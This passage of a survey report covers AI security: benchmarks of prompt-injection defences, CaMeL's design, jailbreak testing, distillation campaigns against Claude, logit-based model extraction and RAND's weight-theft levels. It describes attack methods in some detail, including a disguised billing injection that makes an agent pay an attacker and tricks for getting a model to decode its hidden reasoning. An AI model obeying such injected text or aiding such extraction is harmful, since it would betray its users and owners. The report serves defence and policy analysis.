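| Reminder to ignore instructions | Marking | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marking | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| DataFilter | Filter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
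| Protect AI | Filter | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | Limits on actions | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | Limits on actions | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | Limits on actions | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

The adaptive rate is sometimes lower than the fixed one because Ma and colleagues required each injection to be new. A real attacker could use whichever worked better.

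In one case, the user asked the agent to pay a bill. The fixed attack added text to the bill, presented as an important message to the AI assistant, and PIGuard removed almost all of it. The adaptive attack added what looked like ordinary billing details, including a notice that the payee's account had changed, with no obvious command for a filter to catch. PIGuard let it all through, and the agent paid the attacker.

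Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more to the agent. With PIGuard in place, they succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details, but in 54.2% when it let outside content determine the action, as in "do everything on my to-do list". The 54.2% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 24 cases, built on four user tasks. Success rates followed the same order without any defence.

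Newer models resisted attacks much better without added defences. Adaptive attacks succeeded in 8.7% of cases against GPT-5.4-mini and 1.8% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Adding a filter to such models can reduce their usefulness more than it improves their security. PIGuard reduced the share of tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 47.4%, and lowered attack success by one percentage point.

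Progent's results help explain why two studies can disagree about the same defence. With Progent, the share of tasks GPT-4o-mini completed in AgentDojo fell by only 3.5 percentage points. In AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended work, the share of completed tasks fell from 46.7% to 6.7%, which resembles what Wang and colleagues found. A list of permitted actions works well when it is clear from the request which actions the agent will need.

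A low attack success rate also depends on the attacker's goal. Many benchmarks use injections that abandon the user's task, for example by making the model print a set phrase. Gong and colleagues instead wrote injections that kept most of a correct answer and changed one detail, such as the starting time in a workshop announcement. They gave the attacker three attempts at each task and counted the task as broken if any attempt succeeded. For Meta SecAlign, the attack success rate was 3.2% for the conventional goals and 36.7% for the subtly wrong answers. They used the same attacks on all seven models tested, so this increase did not require an adaptive attacker.

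Ma and colleagues expect that training a filter on AutoDojo's injections would strengthen it, but the attacker could then repeat the search against the improved filter. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre points to a more basic problem, that language models have no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and so treats prompt injection as a risk to manage.

### CaMeL: keeping commands and data apart

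CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, had the lowest attack rates in Ma and colleagues' tests. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two models and let only one of them read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains CaMeL with an example in which an agent must find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message about a meeting.

1. A privileged model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the chat messages. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send the message.
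2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the channel and stores the messages without showing them to the privileged model.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address with its sources and with a list of who may read it. Anything that the program computes from the address receives tags too.
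5. Before the interpreter sends the message, a security policy checks the tool, its inputs and their tags, and allows or refuses the call.

Suppose someone posts an injection in the channel, instructing the agent to forward the whole conversation to an outsider. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can't call a tool, and the program contains no step for forwarding anything. At worst, the model can return a false value, such as the attacker's address instead of Bob's.

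Peters-Gill and colleagues describe this guarantee as control-flow integrity: the agent can make only the tool calls that a plan allows, and only trusted information determines the plan. Untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan the agent takes. If the plan says "if the invoice is overdue, pay it", a false date in the invoice can trigger the payment, but no text in the invoice can add a second payment.

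CaMeL depends on its policies to stop messages to the false address, but this protection conflicts with its usefulness. A policy could block messages to any address that came from untrusted text, but Bob's real address came from the same chat channel, so the policy would also block the legitimate message. Someone has to write policies for each set of tools and decide which of these risks to accept.

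Across the five models that Ma and colleagues tested, CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by between 25 and 51 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini fell from 77.2% to 52.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash from 89.5% to 38.6%. With CaMeL, no attack succeeded in more than 1.8% of cases, and all the successes were in the travel setting. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL out of their tests because most of their attacks were certain to fail against a plan made in advance. They added that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks.

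CaMeL cannot safely do a task whose steps are in untrusted text, such as following the instructions in a file, because the privileged model has to plan without seeing that text. It also does not guarantee that the agent's reports are true. An injection can still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, and a person may act on it.

The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each separately protected by CaMeL but without extra security policies. A user asked the coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, a workplace chat service. The applicant database contained an injected instruction to also email the data to an outside address. The coordinator never showed this text to its own privileged model, but included it with the summary in a request to the messaging agent.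 That agent treated the request as its user's instructions, so its privileged model read the injection and added the email to its plan.

Protecting the agents individually could not guarantee the safety of the whole system, so Peters-Gill and colleagues gave them separate channels for instructions and data. In their benchmark, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with individual protection and 0.0% with the separate channels.

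*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally analyses designs with two models and shows that an attacker who sees the full text of refused requests can learn about the private data in them. Showing the attacker only the name of the refused tool is harmless.

CaMeL's policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as that the agent must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the privileged model's entire program against such rules before the program runs and returns any program that fails to the model for repair. It sometimes rejects a safe program because it simplifies loops.

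### Jailbreak tests

CaMeL trusts the user, so it does not protect against jailbreaks, in which the answer itself is often harmful. Developers therefore rely mainly on training and filters to prevent jailbreaks, and testers often measure how long an expert needs to get past these defences.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request. It has found one in every system it tested, but jailbreaking is getting harder for some models and topics. For requests related to biological misuse, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this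 as an increase from minutes to several hours.

The improvement does not extend to everything a model should refuse. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's tests, the speaker says that on one model, a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful topics took about 10 minutes. Companies have put most of their effort into a few dangerous subjects, so a single figure for a model's resistance can mislead, and so can a screenshot of the model producing something offensive.

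In 2026, testers at the AI Security Institute could still bypass AI systems' safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that they took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. In February, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its testers have also worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on their biological safeguards and found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to a universal jailbreak. The institute shares such findings with the companies so that they can fix the flaws.

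Several hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but it is a small obstacle to a determined group, which has to do the work only once if the jailbreak keeps working and members can share it. These times come from skilled specialists, so a beginner might need much longer or never succeed.

### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

A defence that stops 99% of attempts sounds strong, but many attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chances of another, then all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

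1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 1% and *k* = 100, this is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. An attacker needs 69 attempts for an even chance of success and 230 for a 90% chance. If a defence cuts *p* tenfold, to 0.1%, the attacker needs 1,000 attempts to reach the same 63%, which is still few for an automated attack. In Nasr and colleagues' contest, only 0.3% of submissions succeeded against some pairings of model and defence. At that rate, 1,000 independent submissions would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

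Real attempts are rarely independent, so the formula's estimate can be too high or too low. It is too high when some targets are much harder than others. For example, an attack with an average success rate of 1% might always work on one task in a hundred and never on the rest, so repeating it would achieve nothing.

The search attack on PIGuard shows the size of this error. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 46 queries in the cases where it succeeded. If every query in every case had the same independent chance of success, about 1.5%, fewer than one case in 100,000 would survive 800 queries, but 29% did. Either some cases were much harder, or the search kept trying variations on ideas that did not work. Nasr and colleagues found that most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and they suspect that several separate searches would do better than one long one.

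The formula gives too low an estimate when the attacker learns from failure. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attack scored poorly at first, then found a few partial successes and quickly refined them into an attack that worked. Estimating *p* from its early attempts would have given a very small value.

The defender can also react, for example by blocking an account after repeated refusals or fixing a flaw once someone reports it. That works better against a jailbreaker who needs many conversations than against someone who emails the same injection to thousands of people. The emails are also not independent attempts, because an injection that works on one recipient's assistant will probably work on many others that run the same model with the same defences.

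## Copying a model through its answers: the 2026 distillation campaigns

AI companies commonly block suspicious accounts to defend against both model extraction and jailbreaks. In 2026, American AI companies reported extraction campaigns that spread requests over thousands of accounts to get around this defence. On 23 February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the three used the answers to train their own models. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 151 million exchanges to a fourth company, Alibaba.

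### How distillation works

Researchers call the new model the "student" and the model it imitates the "teacher". An outsider who can only send requests to the teacher starts by writing many prompts on whatever the student should learn, such as repairing faulty code. The outsider sends these to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. Each remaining prompt and its answer become a training example for the student.

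During training, the student reads a prompt and the first part of the teacher's answer, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that the teacher actually wrote. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on, it adds up a penalty, called the loss:

loss = −Σ ln *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yₜ*₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability the student gave to the teacher's token. A token the student gave 10% adds 2.30 to the loss, while one it gave 60% adds 0.51. The program adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total loss, and over many examples the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written.

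A company that distils its own model can also use the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the tokens it did not output, so the student model learns more from each answer. An outsider usually gets only the text and therefore needs more answers.

Distillers can also use the teacher as a grader. Anthropic found that DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a list of criteria. Such scores can reward the student's own answers in reinforcement learning, so the student learns the teacher's judgement without copying its wording.

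The most valuable text is often a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its final answer, because the student can then imitate the intermediate steps as well as the result. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step.

### What the student inherits

The student acquires the teacher's behaviour on the kinds of prompts the distiller sent, and some ability beyond them. It does not receive the teacher's weights, and it can have a different size and design. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, a September 2026 report by Anthropic, describes the company's own experiments on this. A model distilled from a leading one could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects, because better general reasoning improves performance on almost everything.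 Anthropic gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

Distillation does not copy most of the teacher's safeguards. Some of them are separate filters on the owner's servers, which don't process requests sent to the student. The teacher's trained refusals could transfer in principle, but only if the distiller asked forbidden questions and kept the refusals as examples. A distilled model's safety therefore depends on its new developer. Anthropic considers such models "unlikely to retain" its protections, which is plausible but doesn't cover any protections the Chinese developers added themselves.

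### The February accusations

Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools. Moonshot sought those as well, along with data analysis, image understanding and the ability to operate a computer. Besides the grading and the reasoning, DeepSeek asked Claude for inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions, such as ones about dissidents or party leaders. Anthropic suspects that DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

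Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers bought it through proxy services, which resell access to American models. These services run large networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Across the three campaigns, the average account made only about 700 exchanges, which a busy programmer could also reach. A single prompt would not have stood out either. Anthropic's example, a request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

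To work out who was behind the accounts, Anthropic compared IP addresses, request metadata, and the servers they used. Some other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Anthropic traced the metadata to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its published product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

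Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions. It described the types of evidence but did not publish the records, so outsiders cannot check the attributions. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed, a technology news site, reported the accusations.

In response to the campaigns, Anthropic built classifiers to recognise distillation and tools to find coordinated accounts. It also tightened identity checks on education, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had often exploited. It shared technical details with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities.

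### Later campaigns

These measures did not end the campaigns. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts to make more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. The September report raised Alibaba's total and accused seven Chinese developers in all, with figures for five of them.

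| Developer | Exchanges, at least | Period in 2026 | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | Made Claude write out its reasoning before each answer, then trained Qwen models on it |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | Sent its own customers' requests to Claude and saved some of the answers |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Did the same with requests from users of certain coding tools |
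| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Captured Claude's reasoning and had Claude tidy it for training |
| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude |

The totals are not comparable because the periods they cover differ too much. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate was more than three times as high. The June and September figures for Alibaba also overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

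In one ten-day period, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests meant for its Kimi model to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and displayed Claude's answers as Kimi's. Some requests contained secrets, including surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu uploaded by a user probably connected to the Chinese military. DeepSeek likewise forwarded requests that exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. In these cases, the accused companies' own customers were victims as well as Anthropic.

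The remaining two developers got conversations from resellers. SenseTime bought records of people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, who had collected them through intermediary services. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company that offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and Anthropic infers that the reseller exists to collect users' conversations. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that purchases like SenseTime's are especially hard to prevent. The buyer sends nothing to the model, so the model's owner has no unusual traffic to detect and no account to ban.

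Other American companies have made similar accusations. Google reported a campaign of 100,000 queries against its Gemini model (Uren, 2026, *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Three US agencies had already sided with the companies in a joint advisory on 8 September (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies believe the Chinese government probably knew of the campaigns, and they call distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy.

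Parts of this advisory are unreliable. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. R1 came out in January 2025, before several of the listed models existed. Two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after the stated period ended. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3 during 2025, which may explain some of the earlier entries but not those two. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and build on, so using it is hardly evidence of misconduct.

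Nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models' abilities. *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (EconoTimes, 2026) notes that the American disclosures do not quantify it. The number of exchanges is a poor measure, because a few well-chosen examples can teach a model more than many repetitive ones. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer, because it supports export controls on AI chips and argues that people who see Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed don't know about the distillation.

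### The contest over hidden reasoning

After February, the distillers concentrated on Claude's reasoning, while Anthropic worked to hide it. When a developer's program uses Claude over several turns, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue. Anthropic therefore encrypts that reasoning and returns it to the program, which cannot read it but sends it back with the next request.

Moonshot and DeepSeek got around the encryption by saving the encrypted reasoning, opening a new session, and getting Claude to turn it back into ordinary text. Another developer asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. Yet another sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick. Claude rejected the vast majority, but some worked, and the developer used those in a larger campaign.

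Anthropic responded by having Claude summarise its reasoning, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training. It then added a check, described in its *Preserved thinking*, that runs when a program sends back encrypted reasoning. Anthropic's software verifies that the system prompt, tools and earlier messages are the same as when Claude produced the reasoning. If anything has changed, the software returns an error, or drops the reasoning if the developer has chosen that option. This stops a distiller from rewriting the earlier conversation so that Claude will print its reasoning.

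For some models, the check applies only to accounts created since 31 August 2026, the group in which Anthropic saw the most abuse. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, it applies to all accounts. On several models, only the account that produced the reasoning, or a linked account, can reuse it, so a banned distiller can't open a new account and continue from old transcripts.

These measures also affect honest developers. Many programs shorten a long conversation or change the available tools partway through, and developers had to rewrite some of them. Dropping the reasoning keeps such a program running but can greatly increase the amount of text the developer pays for.

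In October, Anthropic reported that the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted through its platform had fallen by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. It also estimated that its classifiers could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. These early results come from the company that designed the defences, and they cannot include conversations that distillers buy elsewhere.

### Exact extraction: recovering part of a model

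Distillation copies what a model can do without revealing how its owner built it. In a 2024 attack described in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered parameters from commercial models but did not copy the models' abilities.

The attack exploited the last step of a language model's calculation. Before choosing a token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers. Companies often keep the length of this list, called the hidden width, secret. A final layer multiplies the list by a large matrix to produce a score for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 50,000 tokens or more while the width is only a few thousand, so only a few thousand of the scores can vary independently.

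Take a toy model with four tokens and a hidden width of two. Its final layer is this matrix *W*, with a row for each token:

| Token | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 |

Suppose four prompts produce the hidden lists (1, 2), (3, 1), (5, 0) and (4, 3). To get the score for token 4 on prompt A, the model calculates 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. An attacker can't see *W* or the hidden lists, but can collect the scores:

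| Token | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

In every row, C equals twice B minus A, and D equals A plus B. Only two of the four columns are independent, so the table has rank two. Adding prompts would not raise the rank, because every set of scores is a combination of the two columns of *W*. The rank therefore equals the model's hidden width.

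With a real model, the attacker sends more prompts than the largest plausible width. Rounding errors make every column look slightly independent, so the attacker calculates how much each independent direction contributes and looks for the point where the contributions drop almost to zero. The same calculation recovers *W*, but only up to a change of coordinates, because many different matrices, each paired with matching hidden lists, would produce identical scores.

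Commercial services did not return complete scores, but some returned the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let users raise or lower the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues could work out the scores one group at a time by raising unlikely tokens' scores until those tokens appeared among the most likely.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes an attack that recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and confirmed that their hidden widths were 1,024 and 2,048. The attack also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which the paper does not disclose. The paper estimates that recovering that model's entire final layer would cost less than $2,000. The attack did not recover any other layers, so nobody could have used it to run a copy of these models.

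OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder. Carlini and colleagues proposed fixes that included refusing requests that both adjust scores and ask for probabilities, and adding a little random noise to the results. Few customers needed the combination that the attack relied on, so providers could restrict it without disrupting many of them. Distillation has no comparable fix, because it uses the same answers that customers pay for.

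### Attack, theft or competition

American officials usually call unauthorised distillation an attack or theft, though neither word specifies which law, if any, the distillers broke. Just Security, a law and policy journal, quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, attributing part of China's progress to "theft via distillation".

Breach of contract is the easiest claim to support. Anthropic's terms forbid this use of Claude, and its regional rules exclude Chinese companies. Anthropic would not have to prove that the answers were secret or that anyone broke into a computer. But a contract binds only those who accept it, and SenseTime may never have accepted Anthropic's terms if it only bought conversations from vendors. A claim against a proxy service that used false identities would also be hard to pursue. Breach of contract is normally a private dispute,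 so it is a weak basis for government sanctions.

Anthropic has better grounds for a trade-secret claim over the hidden reasoning than over the ordinary answers. US law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Anthropic encrypted the reasoning, and the distillers used deception to read it. Ordinary answers are harder to call secret because Anthropic sells them to millions of people, and the law expressly allows reverse engineering. A court could still object to the scale of the copying. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to collect a vast number of publicly available insurance quotes could amount to stealing the database behind them.

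The case for charging distillers with computer crime depends on how they got access. According to Anthropic, proxy services often use stolen passwords, credit cards and API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. Using someone else's key without permission looks much like unauthorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Breaking the terms of a valid account is different, because the Supreme Court decided in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people who are entitled to see information do not violate that law merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Prosecutors would also have to connect the developers to any thefts by the proxy services.

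The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, believes both the hacking law and trade-secret law are probably insufficient against coordinated, state-backed extraction.

Defenders of the Chinese companies describe distillation as ordinary competition. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, former head of a research institute at SenseTime. Tian says the whole industry uses distillation and accuses Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate. Companies have long bought rivals' products to learn from them, and American developers trained their models on enormous amounts of text whose authors never gave permission. It is also hard to see what a distiller has stolen if it pays the listed price for each answer.

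That argument fits training on a rival's answers better than it fits these campaigns, which involved false identities, stolen credentials and customers' private data. A company that distilled Claude through an account in its own name would have broken its contract, but calling that theft would be an exaggeration. The legal label matters less to a security team, which has to detect the same traffic in either case.

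### Measures against distillation

The choice of label also limits which penalties a government can use. In March 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommended that the US government consider sanctions on DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. That law punishes foreigners for serious theft of trade secrets, so the government would first have to decide that distillation qualifies. The institute also proposed adding such companies to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply. Listing requires a finding that a company threatens national security or foreign policy interests, but not proof of theft.

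Congress then began work on a law specifically about extraction. Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 15 April. The bill concerns foreign adversaries who extract "key technical features" of closed-source, American-owned models. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, it would require the government to assess such extraction and publish a list of those responsible, and it would authorise sanctions and Entity List placement. IAPS reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0.

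The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in principle but finds its definition of extraction too broad, because the definition relies heavily on violations of terms of service. AI companies write those terms, so a company could expose more foreign competitors to sanctions by adding a clause to its customer agreement.

On 23 April, the day after the committee's vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a memorandum, NSTM-4, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. In it, the office accuses foreign entities, mostly in China, of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and jailbreaking techniques to extract American models' abilities. The administration promised to share information with companies, help them coordinate, develop good practices and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The State Department also told its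 diplomats to raise the issue abroad and sent a formal protest to Beijing.

Uren found these steps reasonable but weak, and compared them to earlier American responses to intellectual property theft, which failed to stop it over 20 years. Uren prefers tighter export controls on chips, which the memorandum left out. A developer needs computing power to train a student model on the answers it collects, but less than it would need to build a leading model from scratch, so chip controls would probably slow distillers without stopping them.

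Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a separate Senate bill, the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act, on 5 August. The bill is meant to deter foreign actors from taking American models' proprietary capabilities, according to *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026).

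In the September advisory, the three agencies recommend that AI companies watch for signs of distillation, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and compare records with cloud providers and resellers. They also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the collected text is worse for training. This could make a campaign less valuable without alerting the people behind it. But it is riskier than blocking, because a customer suspected by mistake may rely on an altered answer, whereas a blocked customer would see an error and could complain.

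China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the White House's claims "pure slander", and a commerce ministry spokesperson later called the American allegations "groundless and legally unsound". Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the September figures, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). That month, China warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, Martindale reported.

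## Stealing the weights themselves

Someone who copies a model's weights gets the model itself, rather than the imitation that distillation produces. Much of the current thinking about this threat comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and staff at leading AI companies, and used their answers to match kinds of attacker with levels of protection.

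RAND focused on the weights because they are valuable and large. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but anyone with a comparable model's weights could run it for an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so they are harder to smuggle out than the model's design, which an engineer could memorise.

### Routes to the weights

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups, and most are also used in other kinds of hacking and spying. An attacker can run malicious code on the company's machines, steal an employee's password, or find a less protected copy of the weights. The attacker can also compromise a supplier, bribe or blackmail an employee, or get an accomplice hired. Physical methods range from a $180 USB cable that gives remote control of a computer to an armed break-in. One group is specific to AI and includes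 extraction, distillation, and prompts that make the system run an attacker's code. RAND leaves out other prompt injections because they are less likely to help an attacker reach the weights.

The experts estimated how likely each kind of attacker would be to succeed by each route against an average technology company. Eight routes were probably feasible only for leading state hackers. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical intrusion, supply chains and human spies. They generally considered insiders a serious risk. A company has to guard all these routes, because even excellent network security does not protect a forgotten second copy of the weights.

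### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a security level for each, SL1 to SL5. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular updates |
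| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Storage of weights on servers only, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, two-person approval of sensitive code, background checks |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on outgoing data, a ban on phones near the weights |
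| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | A completely isolated network or purpose-built tamper-proof hardware, armed guards |

The same government can belong to either of the top two classes, depending on the operation. OC4 covers operations that a leading state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the few it cares about most.

The upper levels also require independent layers of defence: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. RAND asks for this many because states collect zero-days (software flaws not yet known to the vendor) and may be able to break several layers at once.

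The experts mostly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but disagreed sharply about what would stop the most capable attackers. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that developing the necessary measures might take about five years and require help from national security agencies.

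### What AI companies claim or aim for

RAND's security levels are advisory, and companies mostly set their own security targets in voluntary safety policies. The US National Security Agency has orders to write guidance against model theft, and the European Union imposes security duties on developers of the largest models.

Anthropic first applied its main standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). ASL-3 covers criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but excludes some of the insiders that RAND's similarly named SL3 is meant to stop. Anthropic widened this exclusion the same month from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). Depending on who counts as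 sophisticated, the standard may not cover many of the employees best placed to steal the weights.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in February 2026 recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could help experts make new biological or chemical weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes, and for models that could automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 on its own. It plans to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for the weapons threat, and it promises ambitious security projects for automated research. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the previous policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not implement the required protections. The company now argues that some of those commitments make sense only if competitors match them.

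A security blogger recounts in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic puts states with new chains of zero-days outside the scope of ASL-3 and concludes that no leading developer, itself included, can withstand them. The company's report lists ten controls on the weights, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval for access, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. But Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them without saying which, so outsiders can't tell how complete the controls are.

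Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 used RAND's levels, recommending SL2 for models that could give significant help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. These are targets for future abilities and do not show how well current models are protected. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The laboratories do not publish their levels, so this is one person's estimate.

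### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) a second could send the file in about 4.4 hours. If the data centre caps outgoing traffic at 50 gigabytes (GB) a day, the transfer takes 40 days, even if the thief uses the entire allowance and leaves none for answers to customers.

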